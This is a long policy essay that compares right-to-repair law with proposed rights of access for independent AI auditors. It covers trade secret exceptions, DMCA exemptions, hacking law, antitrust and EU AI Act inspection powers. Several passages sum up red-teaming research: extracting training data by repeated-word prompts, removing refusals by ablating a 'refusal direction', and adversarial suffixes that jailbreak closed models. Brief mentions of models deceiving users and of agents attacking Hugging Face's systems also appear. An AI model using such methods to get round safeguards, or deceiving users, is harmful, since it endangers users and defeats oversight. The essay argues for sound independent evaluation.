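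Texas law, by contrast, protects trade secrets "except as necessary for the diagnosis, maintenance, or repair" of the equipment, in the words of the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Maryland's law on powered wheelchairs, reprinted by Counsel Stack, similarly removes the protection when a repairer needs the information for the repair.

Suppose a wheelchair's new motor controller will not run without a calibration value that the manufacturer keeps secret. In Maryland, the manufacturer would have to supply the value but could withhold the method for calculating it, because the repairer doesn't need the method. If Maryland had New York's clause, the manufacturer could withhold both, and the user might need an authorised technician to finish the job.

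The exception has a real drawback, since information is no longer secret once thousands of repairers have it. But most repairs require only instructions and settings, which would be of limited help to a company designing a rival product. Carmakers have also long been subject to a similar exception for secrets they share with dealers.

### A needed-for-the-audit exception

An AI developer's most valuable secrets are often much closer to what an auditor needs than a manufacturer's are to what a repairer needs. The way a developer rewards a model in training may both give the developer an advantage over competitors and explain why the model deceives users. If an AI law protected every trade secret, as New York's repair law does, the developer could withhold that information when auditors needed it most.

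A clause based on the Texas and Maryland exceptions might read: "Nothing in this Act requires a developer to disclose a trade secret to an outside evaluator, except to the extent that the evaluator needs it to answer a question approved by the regulator." An evaluator auditing whether a hiring model favours men would mostly need the model's answers, and the training method would stay secret. If the audit were about whether training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, the developer would have to show the evaluator the reward rules and examples of how they worked. The developer could still withhold techniques that only made training faster, and it normally wouldn't have to hand over a copy of the weights.

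It is harder to judge what an evaluator "needs" than what a repairer needs. A repair is finished when the machine works, but an evaluator can always argue that one more data set would help. The evaluator should have to explain why less sensitive material would not answer the question, and the developer should be able to offer a substitute. If they disagree, the independent body that admits evaluators could inspect the material privately and decide within, say, ten working days. Without a deadline, a developer could delay until it had replaced the model.

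Under repair law, any owner of the product may be entitled to the information, so disclosing it can amount to publishing it. An AI law could limit disclosure to a few named people who are bound to keep the information confidential, which would help the developer keep its trade secret protection. The public report would need its own rules on redactions, because evaluators and developers already disagree about them.

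The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know a secret. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with a hundred. The real probabilities are unknown, but a developer would have good reason to accept a small team and resist an open-ended list. A small developer whose main advantage is one clever training method would probably lose more from a leak than a large one that also has far more computing power. Any developer would also need staff time to prepare material and argue about what the evaluator needed.

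New York's definitions would cause other problems if legislators copied them into an AI law. They cover only hardware and exclude products sold only under business contracts, which is how many AI services are sold. A law limited to products on sale would also miss models that developers use only internally. The start date would matter less, because people keep phones for years but developers often replace models within months.

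Developers might also respond to an exception for information needed in an audit by keeping fewer records, since nobody can demand a document that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the law would have to list the records developers must keep, such as the reward rules for each training run and any changes to them.

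## Digital locks and terms of service: testing without the vendor's consent

People who can't make a vendor hand over information can still examine its product themselves if the law allows it. Since 2015, farmers, mechanics and security researchers have gained much of this freedom through exemptions from US copyright law. AI researchers asked for a similar exemption in 2024, but the Copyright Office opposed it, mainly because copyright law was not what blocked the researchers' access.

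### The ban on bypassing locks

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, largely to protect films, music and software from piracy. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by breaking encryption. It separately prohibits making, selling or giving away tools and services designed mainly for that purpose. Since a tractor's software is a copyrighted work, a farmer who broke its encryption to fix the tractor could violate section 1201 without pirating anything. The copyright owner could claim $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proving a loss.

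Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from the ban. Applicants must show that the ban is probably preventing lawful uses, or soon will. The Office's head, the Register of Copyrights, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Each exemption lasts three years. Supporters can ask for renewal on a short form, but serious opposition leads to a full review. Consumer Reports (2017) used the form to request renewal of the exemption that lets people move a phone to another network.

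The table shows how the exemptions grew. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) covers the broadest expansion, and the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemptions now in force.

| Year | Vehicles | Other devices | Security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Repair by the owner, excluding telematics and entertainment software | No general repair exemption | Consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices |
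| 2018 | The owner no longer has to do the work | Phones, home appliances and home systems | Any kind of device |
| 2021 | Boats and ships added | Most consumer devices, and medical equipment | Breaking another law no longer cancels the exemption |
| 2024 | Owners and lessees may access operational data | Commercial kitchen equipment in shops and restaurants | Renewed |

In 2015 Deere told the Copyright Office that a buyer gets only an implied licence to run a tractor's software. Carmakers warned of unsafe modifications, and in July the EPA opposed the vehicle exemption because owners might weaken emissions controls. Supporters replied that repairing a machine doesn't infringe copyright. In September the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

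Repair campaigners cited Volkswagen as proof that outsiders should be able to inspect a car's code. The case supports them only in part, because researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road. Outsiders did need the code to learn how the cheating worked, which *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) later explained.

The 2024 exemption for vehicle data covers records such as fuel use and location, which both fleet owners and garages want. Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* quotes the Register's finding that the ban on circumvention was hindering owners and lessees who wanted to access, store and share this data. The carmakers' alliance had opposed the exemption as unnecessary. The exemption only lets owners break locks on data stored in the vehicle. It doesn't require carmakers to send back data they have moved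 to their own servers.

### Legal to bypass, illegal to share the tool

The Librarian of Congress can suspend the ban on circumventing digital locks. The statute does not extend that power to the ban on circumvention tools, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

Suppose a programmer writes software that unlocks the engine computer in her own combine harvester. The exemption protects her when she uses the software herself. If she sells 500 copies to other farmers, she risks between $100,000 and $1.25 million in damages, even if every buyer makes only lawful repairs. Without her software, each farmer would have to write their own, and hardly any could. The Copyright Office dropped the owner-only wording in 2018 so that owners could get help, but it did not settle whether a repair shop that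 bypasses locks for paying customers is selling an illegal service.

Copyright owners have a reason to want the ban on tools. Software that unlocks a games console for repair may also let it run pirated games. This argument is much weaker for Deere than for a games company, because a combine harvester has little on it that anyone would want to pirate.

Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter told Congress in May 2026 that the time was ripe to consider making some exemptions permanent, including the one for farm machinery (Association of Research Libraries, *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*). Farmers would then not have to ask for the exemption again every three years, but most would still have no lawful source of tools unless Congress also changed the ban on supplying them.

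### The request for AI research

The 2024 request began with a petition by Jonathan Weiss. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), he wanted researchers to be free to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms, study the biases built into them, and share their methods and findings. Supporters called this "trustworthiness" research and extended the term to research on other harmful outputs, such as sexually explicit content and copies of protected works.

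The security exemption did not clearly cover such work. Ranking women's job applications below men's is a serious fault in a model, but it doesn't let anybody break into a computer. The exemption also applies only to a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to somebody else's computer with that person's authorisation. For a closed-weight model, the developer would have to give that authorisation.

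The supporters included a group of academic AI researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies. The council cited the large number of signatures on a letter about the subject as evidence that legal uncertainty was deterring good-faith research (Hacking Policy Council, 2024). The NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also supported an exemption (NTIA, 2024). Groups representing film and music companies opposed it, arguing that the proposed class was too broad and the evidence too thin.

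Perlmutter recommended refusal, and the Librarian followed her advice. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her main finding, that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201.

This reasoning is persuasive. If a developer closes a researcher's account after 2,000 awkward prompts, an exemption would protect her from a copyright claim, but the developer could still refuse to reopen the account. Unlike a farmer with a locked tractor, she can't run her tests without the developer's server.

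The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation, *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), also clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council had requested the clarification, and the Center houses the Council, so it had some interest in calling the result a win. But the clarification makes sense for a prompt that gets around a model's refusal, because the researcher has typed text into a box meant for text and has not broken any encryption.

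Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, slightly overstated the case when he told Security Magazine that researchers could now use these techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". The Register's view doesn't bind a court, and companies still bring claims under section 1201 about online services. Google, for example, sued SerpApi, which sells automated access to search results, for scraping its pages. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports that a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but let Google try again. A university would probably win such a case, but the risk of being sued might still deter a doctoral student.

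### The round that ends in 2027

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Register plans to recommend renewing every current exemption but one. It groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter, names six of the ten classes. They cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two video game topics, and none concerns testing AI models. Gayed doesn't name the other four, so a new request to allow such testing could be among them. When considering a renewal, the Office confirmed that an existing exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities bypass locks on books to compile training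 data for a model, within certain limits. A university researcher may therefore have more freedom to break a lock to train a model than to get past a developer's restrictions to test one.

The exemption in doubt is the one for medical devices. Eight petitioners asked to renew it, and opponents included Philips and the device makers' association AdvaMed. AdvaMed argued that the software for servicing a scanner is a separate work from the software that runs it, with its own locks, and that manufacturers sell it separately. The servicing company Trimedx described a repair for which it could not get the necessary software keys, so it had to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and a machine that didn't work. Weeks earlier, an appeals court had upheld the exemption because such access is likely to be fair use, according to *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For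 DMCA* (Mealey's, 2026). Despite that ruling, supporters have to prove their case again to renew the exemption.

### Terms of service and closed accounts

Anyone who uses a closed-weight model agrees to the developer's terms of service. In 2024 OpenAI's terms prohibited users from trying to discover the underlying components of its models, getting around rate limits, or trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Evaluators have to try to get past safeguards to test whether they work, so these terms, read literally, would forbid much of their job.

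The developer rarely needs to sue, because it can close the tester's account. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, and banned him again when he opened new accounts. In 2021 Facebook had similarly disabled the accounts of New York University staff who were studying political advertising.

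Developers can't easily exempt researchers from these rules based on their prompts, because a researcher who checks whether a model will explain how to build a bomb sends the same prompts as somebody who wants to build one. A system that suspends both accounts is working as intended, and a developer that waited for proof of bad intent could be too late. But the suspended researcher loses both her access and the chance to repeat the test on the same model, and other researchers may decide to study safer topics.

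### Computer-misuse law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. For years prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms exceeded their authorised access. On that reading, a researcher who ignored a clause about safeguards might have committed a federal crime.

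The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade using it this way. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The majority described the test as whether the gates are up or down, but left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

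A paying user who coaxes a model into a forbidden answer seems fairly safe under this test, because the developer has given the user access and the user is asking for text the service can produce. A person who steals an employee's password to read training logs plainly fails it. A user who opens a second account after a ban falls in between, because the developer has withdrawn its permission. A federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook formally demanded that it stop.

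The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it defines research in terms of security flaws, so work on bias may fall outside it. A researcher who defeats a hacking claim can also still be liable for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. Later that year, another judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

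### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not face legal action or other penalties. On 5 March 2024, more than 100 researchers, journalists and lawyers published an open letter asking AI companies to offer one to independent evaluators. The letter later passed 350 signatories. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a position paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, set out the details.

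Their proposal asks the developer for two promises, one legal and one technical. The legal promise is not to sue over good-faith research, provided the researcher follows the usual rules for reporting vulnerabilities, such as protecting users' privacy and giving the developer time to fix a serious flaw. The technical promise is not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could vet applicants in advance, so that the developer would not have to judge intent from prompts and could not choose only friendly testers. A researcher suspended by mistake would be told why and could appeal.

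The technical half would probably make more difference, since the known cases mostly involve closed accounts and a promise not to sue doesn't reopen them. Developers also have more reason to resist this half, because somebody could pass the vetting and then misuse the account. Developers could limit the damage by approving a particular project for a fixed period and by keeping the strongest filters on topics such as biological weapons unless the project required removing them.

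A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues addressed what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a central body that passes reports to every company affected. Each report would identify the system and version and explain how to reproduce the flaw.

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions it began to output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT started warning people who made the same request that they might be violating its terms of service. The warning may have protected private data, but it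 also discouraged other researchers from checking whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

### What developers have changed

After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety as well as conventional security testing. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for techniques that defeated its safeguards across many topics, though at first only to people it invited. These bounties pay researchers to do what the ordinary terms forbid. But the developer chooses the subject, so someone who finds political bias may have nowhere to report it.

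The most general promise is in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Signatories agree not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they admit under the code, if those evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. The promise covers publishing results as well as testing. It does less to protect someone the developer has never admitted, such as a journalist with an ordinary subscription.

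### What stays on the server

A safe harbour or copyright exemption can protect a researcher from penalties for querying a model, but it doesn't oblige the developer to hand over the weights or logs on its servers. Breaking in to take them would still be a crime under *Van Buren*, whatever the researcher's motives.

A safe harbour would not have helped the auditors in Goyal and colleagues' swapped-answer experiment, because extra queries were useless to them without the model's internal values. But a bias audit may need little more than the freedom to send thousands of queries under several test identities. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles on job websites to look for discrimination, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the hacking law.

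Section 1201 could become more important if vendors put encrypted models in the products they sell. The owner of a phone or car that runs such a model on its own chip has the weights, and only a digital lock prevents access to them, as with the software in a tractor. The current exemptions might let the owner bypass that lock to repair the device or look for a security flaw, but they don't clearly protect a study of the model's bias.

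### Open-weight models

Researchers with an open-weight model don't need an account, so the developer can't suspend them. They have full white-box access and can keep the same version for years. A licence may restrict some uses, but there is usually no digital lock to bypass.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied why chat models refuse harmful requests, using models whose weights anyone can download. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. Removing that direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The method worked on 13 models with up to 72 billion weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can also use the method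 for harmful purposes, which is the strongest argument developers have for not publishing them.

Work on open models can also expose faults in closed ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of open-weight models to find odd-looking strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. They then tried the strings on closed models through ordinary access. Their best combination of strings worked on 87.9 per cent of test requests to GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent of those to GPT-4, but only 2.1 per cent of those to Claude 2. A flaw shared so widely is a good reason to set up the central reporting body that Longpre and Klyman's group wants.

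Developers who publish a model's weights usually don't publish its training data, their internal tests or records of how people use it. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models as well as the weights, so an outsider can trace a faulty answer back to the documents that may have caused it. Learning whether a closed model has the same fault for the same reason requires examining its activations and training records, and the developer decides who may do that.

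## Ownership, competition and public protection: the grounds for a right of access

A developer normally has the right to decide who uses its servers, so a court or legislature needs a reason to override that right. Repairers have argued that the customer owns the machine, that the manufacturer is abusing its control of the repair market, and that the public suffers when machines go wrong. The public protection argument suits AI auditors much better than the other two.

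### What a buyer owns

The Repair Association's credo, as EFF reproduces it, begins "If you bought it, you should own it." The leading modern authority for this idea is a case about printer cartridges. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at full price or for about 20 per cent less. Customers who took the discount signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark, and a chip prevented reuse. Other companies collected the empty cartridges, got around the chip, and refilled and sold the cartridges. In 2010 Lexmark began suing these companies for patent infringement.

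In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge. Lexmark might still be able to enforce its contracts with the original customers, but the companies that refilled the cartridges had not signed those contracts. The Association of Research Libraries (2017) quotes the Court's comparison with a business that restores used cars. As long as the customers own the cars, "the shop is free to repair and resell those vehicles".

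*Lexmark* removed an obstacle for the refillers, but it didn't oblige Lexmark to supply them with toner or explain how the chip worked. Legislatures had to pass separate laws to create a duty to supply manuals and software. An auditor who owned a copy of a model therefore couldn't use *Lexmark* to demand the model's training logs.

The ruling also depends on a sale. Software companies usually say they license their programs rather than sell them, and Deere made a similar argument about the software in its tractors. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted that a customer of the design-software company Autodesk was only a licensee. A person who queries a hosted model has even fewer rights than a licensee, and no right to inspect the model, because they never receive a copy.

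Robert Gomulkiewicz, a law professor writing in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2022), argues that customers may find it impossible to repair software that runs in the cloud. He thinks legislators should pay more attention to whether customers can refuse an update or return to an earlier version. A right to do so would help a business whose chatbot got worse after an update, and an auditor could use it to finish testing one version of a model. But it would be a new consumer right, because the customer doesn't own a copy of the software.

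### Businesses that license or fine-tune a model

A business that runs a licensed model on its own computers is in a position closer to the farmer's. *An Emergent Legal Right to Repair Electronic Devices*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar dispute over StorageTek's data-storage machines, whose software started whenever a customer switched them on. StorageTek sued an independent repair company that had bypassed a password to read the machines' error messages.

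In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the repair company. Copyright law lets a machine's owner copy its software for maintenance or repair, or authorise someone else to do so. The court held that StorageTek's licence let customers hire an outsider. It also held that the error messages were not trade secrets, because they had never been confidential.

A hospital running a licensed model on its own servers could make the same argument if it hired a specialist to fix a fault. The argument would be weaker for an audit of whether the model treats patients fairly, because the exemption is for maintenance and repair. The specialist would also work for the hospital, which could end the job or keep an embarrassing report private.

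A business that fine-tunes a model through an API is in a weaker position, because it supplies the examples but the developer keeps the customised weights. Developers can store the changes as a small separate file that adjusts the original model. The business has a reasonable moral claim to that file, since its data shaped the changes, but the file is useless without the original model. The business's legal rights will depend mostly on the contract.

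In each of these cases, the customer has the claim and can share it with a specialist it hires. An auditor not hired by such a customer has no ownership claim.

### Kodak's copiers

Competition law can protect repairers who own none of the machines they fix. In the leading case, *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, 18 independent companies serviced Kodak's photocopiers and microfilm equipment for much less than Kodak charged. According to the 1992 opinion (reprinted by FindLaw), Kodak responded in 1985 and 1986 by selling parts only to owners who used Kodak's service or did their own repairs. It also got its suppliers to agree not to sell the parts to anyone else. Many of the independents went out of business.

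Kodak argued that competition from other copier makers made it impossible to overcharge for repairs, because customers would buy another brand. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, refused to assume this without evidence. Buyers can't easily predict a machine's lifetime repair costs, and once they own an expensive one, they may tolerate high repair prices because switching brands would cost even more. The Court also rejected Kodak's claim that a single brand can never be a market of its own, since the owner of a Kodak copier has to buy parts that fit it.

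Kodak said it was protecting the quality of its service and that customers would blame it for other companies' bad repairs. The Court pointed out that Kodak was assuming customers couldn't tell a bad machine from a bad repair, even though it also claimed they were shrewd enough to work out lifetime repair costs.

The Court decided only that the case could go to trial, but a jury later found against Kodak. Even so, *Kodak* is a difficult precedent to rely on. Arnold & Porter's *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak* (2012) counts it as one of only two cases in 20 years in which the Supreme Court had sided with an antitrust plaintiff. Lower courts have often limited it to vendors that tighten their rules after customers are locked in. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that companies generally have no antitrust duty to help their rivals.

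Repairers can still use these arguments, as the case against Deere showed. Communications of the ACM describes another case in which Philips sued an independent company that had obtained a login to service Philips medical equipment. The company replied that Philips had introduced the login requirement to shut out competitors, and the judge allowed this counterclaim to proceed.

### Who could sue over AI evaluation

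An AI developer that sold monitoring to its business customers could be in Kodak's position. Suppose an insurer has built a chatbot on one developer's model, and moving to another would cost $300,000. The developer stops independent monitoring companies from reading the chatbot's logs, then raises the price of its own monitoring by $40,000 a year. The insurer could pay the increase for seven years and still spend less than it would by moving. An excluded monitoring company would have a plausible case, especially if the developer had allowed access when the insurer signed up.

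Much outside evaluation isn't bought and sold. METR and Transluce took no payment from OpenAI for their work, and no developer sells the public an independent evaluation of its own model. A court might therefore find no market for the developer to monopolise. US law also requires a private plaintiff seeking antitrust damages to show an injury to its business or property. An excluded commercial auditor or an overcharged customer might be able to show that, but a university researcher whose account was closed probably couldn't.

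The FTC or a state could sue without having lost money itself, but it would still need to show harm to competition. Repair campaigners have estimated such harm. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of the mechanics surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software, and values the time independent shops lose to manufacturers' software at about $12 billion a year. All three authors work for organisations that campaign for repair rights, so the total may be too high, but antitrust courts do recognise lost business as harm. A model that secretly deceives its users may do just as much damage without raising prices.

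The competition argument would be stronger if a law made AI audits compulsory. If that law let developers choose who could do the audits, it would give them control over a market the law had created. Arena Magazine's *The Right to Machines' Souls* recounts that Congress saw a similar problem in 1990. If every car had to have an emissions computer that only dealers could service, carmakers would gain a captive repair business, so Congress made them share their tools and knowledge.

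### People who never bought the product

The Clean Air Act required access to the car's computer largely to protect people who breathe the exhaust, whether or not they own a car. AI models can also harm people who never chose to use them. A job applicant rejected by an employer's model has no contract with the developer. Hugging Face had not bought the OpenAI agents that attacked its systems. Those harmed in these ways could not claim a right of access based on ownership, and few could show harm to competition.

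If access is meant to protect the public, the duty to provide it should be owed to the public, and evaluators should not be able to waive it in a private agreement like the Farm Bureau's memorandum. A regulator would decide which risks justify an audit and what material the audit requires.

The regulator could also limit access to qualified people. This would be hard to justify under an ownership right, since a farmer needs no certificate to mend his own tractor. It makes sense for an audit, because most people can't interpret a model's activations and don't need to see them to benefit from the results.

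The main drawback is that such a right covers only the danger named in the law. The federal emissions rules gave garages no right of access for other repairs, and an AI law aimed at catastrophic accidents might similarly give none to a researcher who studies political bias.

*The Right to AI* (2025) proposes a much broader, collective right for the public to help decide an AI system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks. It contrasts this with individual rights to an explanation or a correction. Auditors don't need a right that broad, just as California can inspect cars for pollution without letting the public design engines.

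Developers would probably object that forced disclosure takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. But it found no taking when Monsanto had submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it. The company had a stronger claim for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality. An AI law should therefore settle who may see the material, and what they may publish, before developers hand it over.

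### An audit the owner doesn't want

One objection to the repair comparison is that a mechanic does what the owner asks, while an auditor may examine a model against its owner's wishes. Arena Magazine describes the repair debate as a conflict between consumers who want to fix their own machines and creators who want to design products freely. An AI developer is both creator and owner, so the slogan that owners should control their machines, applied literally, would help the developer keep auditors out.

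Repair law has always served other interests besides the owner's. The diagnostic port that a mechanic uses to fix a car also lets a California emissions inspector fail it, even if the owner objects. The emissions rules are therefore a better precedent for auditing AI models than the campaign for tractor repair, although that campaign gives the slogan "right to repair" its appeal.

Unwelcome inspections need safeguards that ordinary repairs don't. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during periods when inspectors visited. Another study found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews in advance. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, which creates a similar risk. An AI auditor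 should be able to choose whom to interview and to request some records without notice.

### A leak that nobody can recall

The strongest objection is that misuse of access to AI model internals could do harm on a larger scale than misuse of a repair manual, which endangers a few machines. Nobody can recall model weights once they leak. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) accepts that opening AI systems helps independent oversight, but warns that it can also save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars.

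Repair information can also reveal secrets. Arena Magazine's contributor says he has used competitors' public service guides to work out how well their machines perform. He gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines and strictly limits who can get near them. So vendors of physical goods face a milder form of the same problem, but legislators have still required them to share what repairers need.

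The difference in scale should still limit the access auditors can claim. Repair law is a reasonable precedent for letting them inspect and test a model, but a poor one for giving them a copy. *Structured access* (2022) proposed giving approved researchers deeper access to a hosted model if they agreed not to share anything that would help others reproduce it. It also suggested a central organisation to host many developers' models. This would spare small laboratories the cost of building their own systems, but one break-in could expose several companies' weights.

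Nobody has measured how much each kind of access increases the risk of theft. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unanswered research question.

### Financial audit and accident investigation

For their proposed AI audits, Brundage and colleagues draw heavily on financial audit, in which an outsider examines a company's confidential records and publishes an opinion on its accounts. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second level soon for the leading ones, but consider the top two not yet feasible.

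Financial audits have a similar purpose to AI audits, and they have already failed in a well-known case. Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, which overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. Brundage's group wants a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

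Raji's group compared 13 audit systems and found that all gave auditors some access to confidential information. The table shows four that use outside auditors.

| What auditors examine | Which cases | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies' accounts | All | The company | Site visits, financial statements, information on governance |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | All | The company | Site visits, emissions and product data, interviews |
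| Clinical trials | Those that attract complaints | The regulator | Site visits, patient records |
| Nursing homes | All | The regulator | Site visits, clinical records, surveys, interviews |

Raji's group describes a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the companies they audited. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Legislators should therefore give AI auditors the same access that financial auditors have, but should not let AI companies hire and pay them.

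Financial audit also lacks repair law's rules on standard interfaces and equal access to tools. Auditors rarely need such rules, because accountants work from agreed standards and companies keep their books in a form that any accountant can read. But an AI evaluator may be unable to interpret a model's activations without the developer's own tools, and the repair rules deal with that problem.

Accident investigation is a better model once something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers record changes to each model version and set up secure ways for investigators to examine their systems. It argues that a severe enough incident could justify grey-box or white-box access. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proposal by Machado, Gor and Bilgin of The Future Society, a think tank, to give some outsiders a statutory right to incident data.

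In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board leads accident investigations and can demand evidence, while the manufacturer's engineers help to interpret it. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating, but victims have to prove their case with other evidence. An AI law could adopt the same arrangement. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have set the scope of the July investigation.

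Accident investigators usually arrive after somebody has noticed the harm. A hiring model could reject qualified women for years without causing anything that looks like an accident. Regular inspection can find such a fault earlier.

European law on researchers' access to the data of large online platforms is an even closer precedent in one way, because it covers records that never leave a company's servers. But it was designed to help researchers study how platforms affect society, so it offers little guidance on how to read a model's activations or which of the developer's tools an outsider should get.

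## Access duties in AI law, compared with repair statutes

The European Union can now order an AI developer to give officials as much access to its model as the developer's own staff have. American states mostly require developers to publish safety documents, report the worst incidents and, in some cases, pay for an audit. None of these laws gives an outside evaluator a claim it can make directly against the vendor, as repair law gives an independent garage.

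### The EU's power to inspect a model

Under article 91 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the European Commission may require developers of general-purpose models to hand over the documents they must draw up and any other information it needs to check their compliance. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, developers that fail to respond, or that supply incomplete or misleading information, face fines.

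*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when article 91 has not produced enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate risks large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, which car-repair rules have never required.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees". This goes further than an ordinary equal-access rule, because a developer can't refuse access to something on the ground that its own staff have never looked at it.

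The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters when an evaluator has to run thousands of tests. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the developer doesn't learn the questions.

Only the Commission can use these powers, though it may appoint independent experts to act for it. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce have all had agreements with OpenAI in 2026, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. Developers may object to an expert but can't choose one. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish.

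Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*), and the detailed rules came into force eight days later (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). No evaluation under article 92 is publicly known so far.

### The code of practice and platform data

Developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, signatories bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified.

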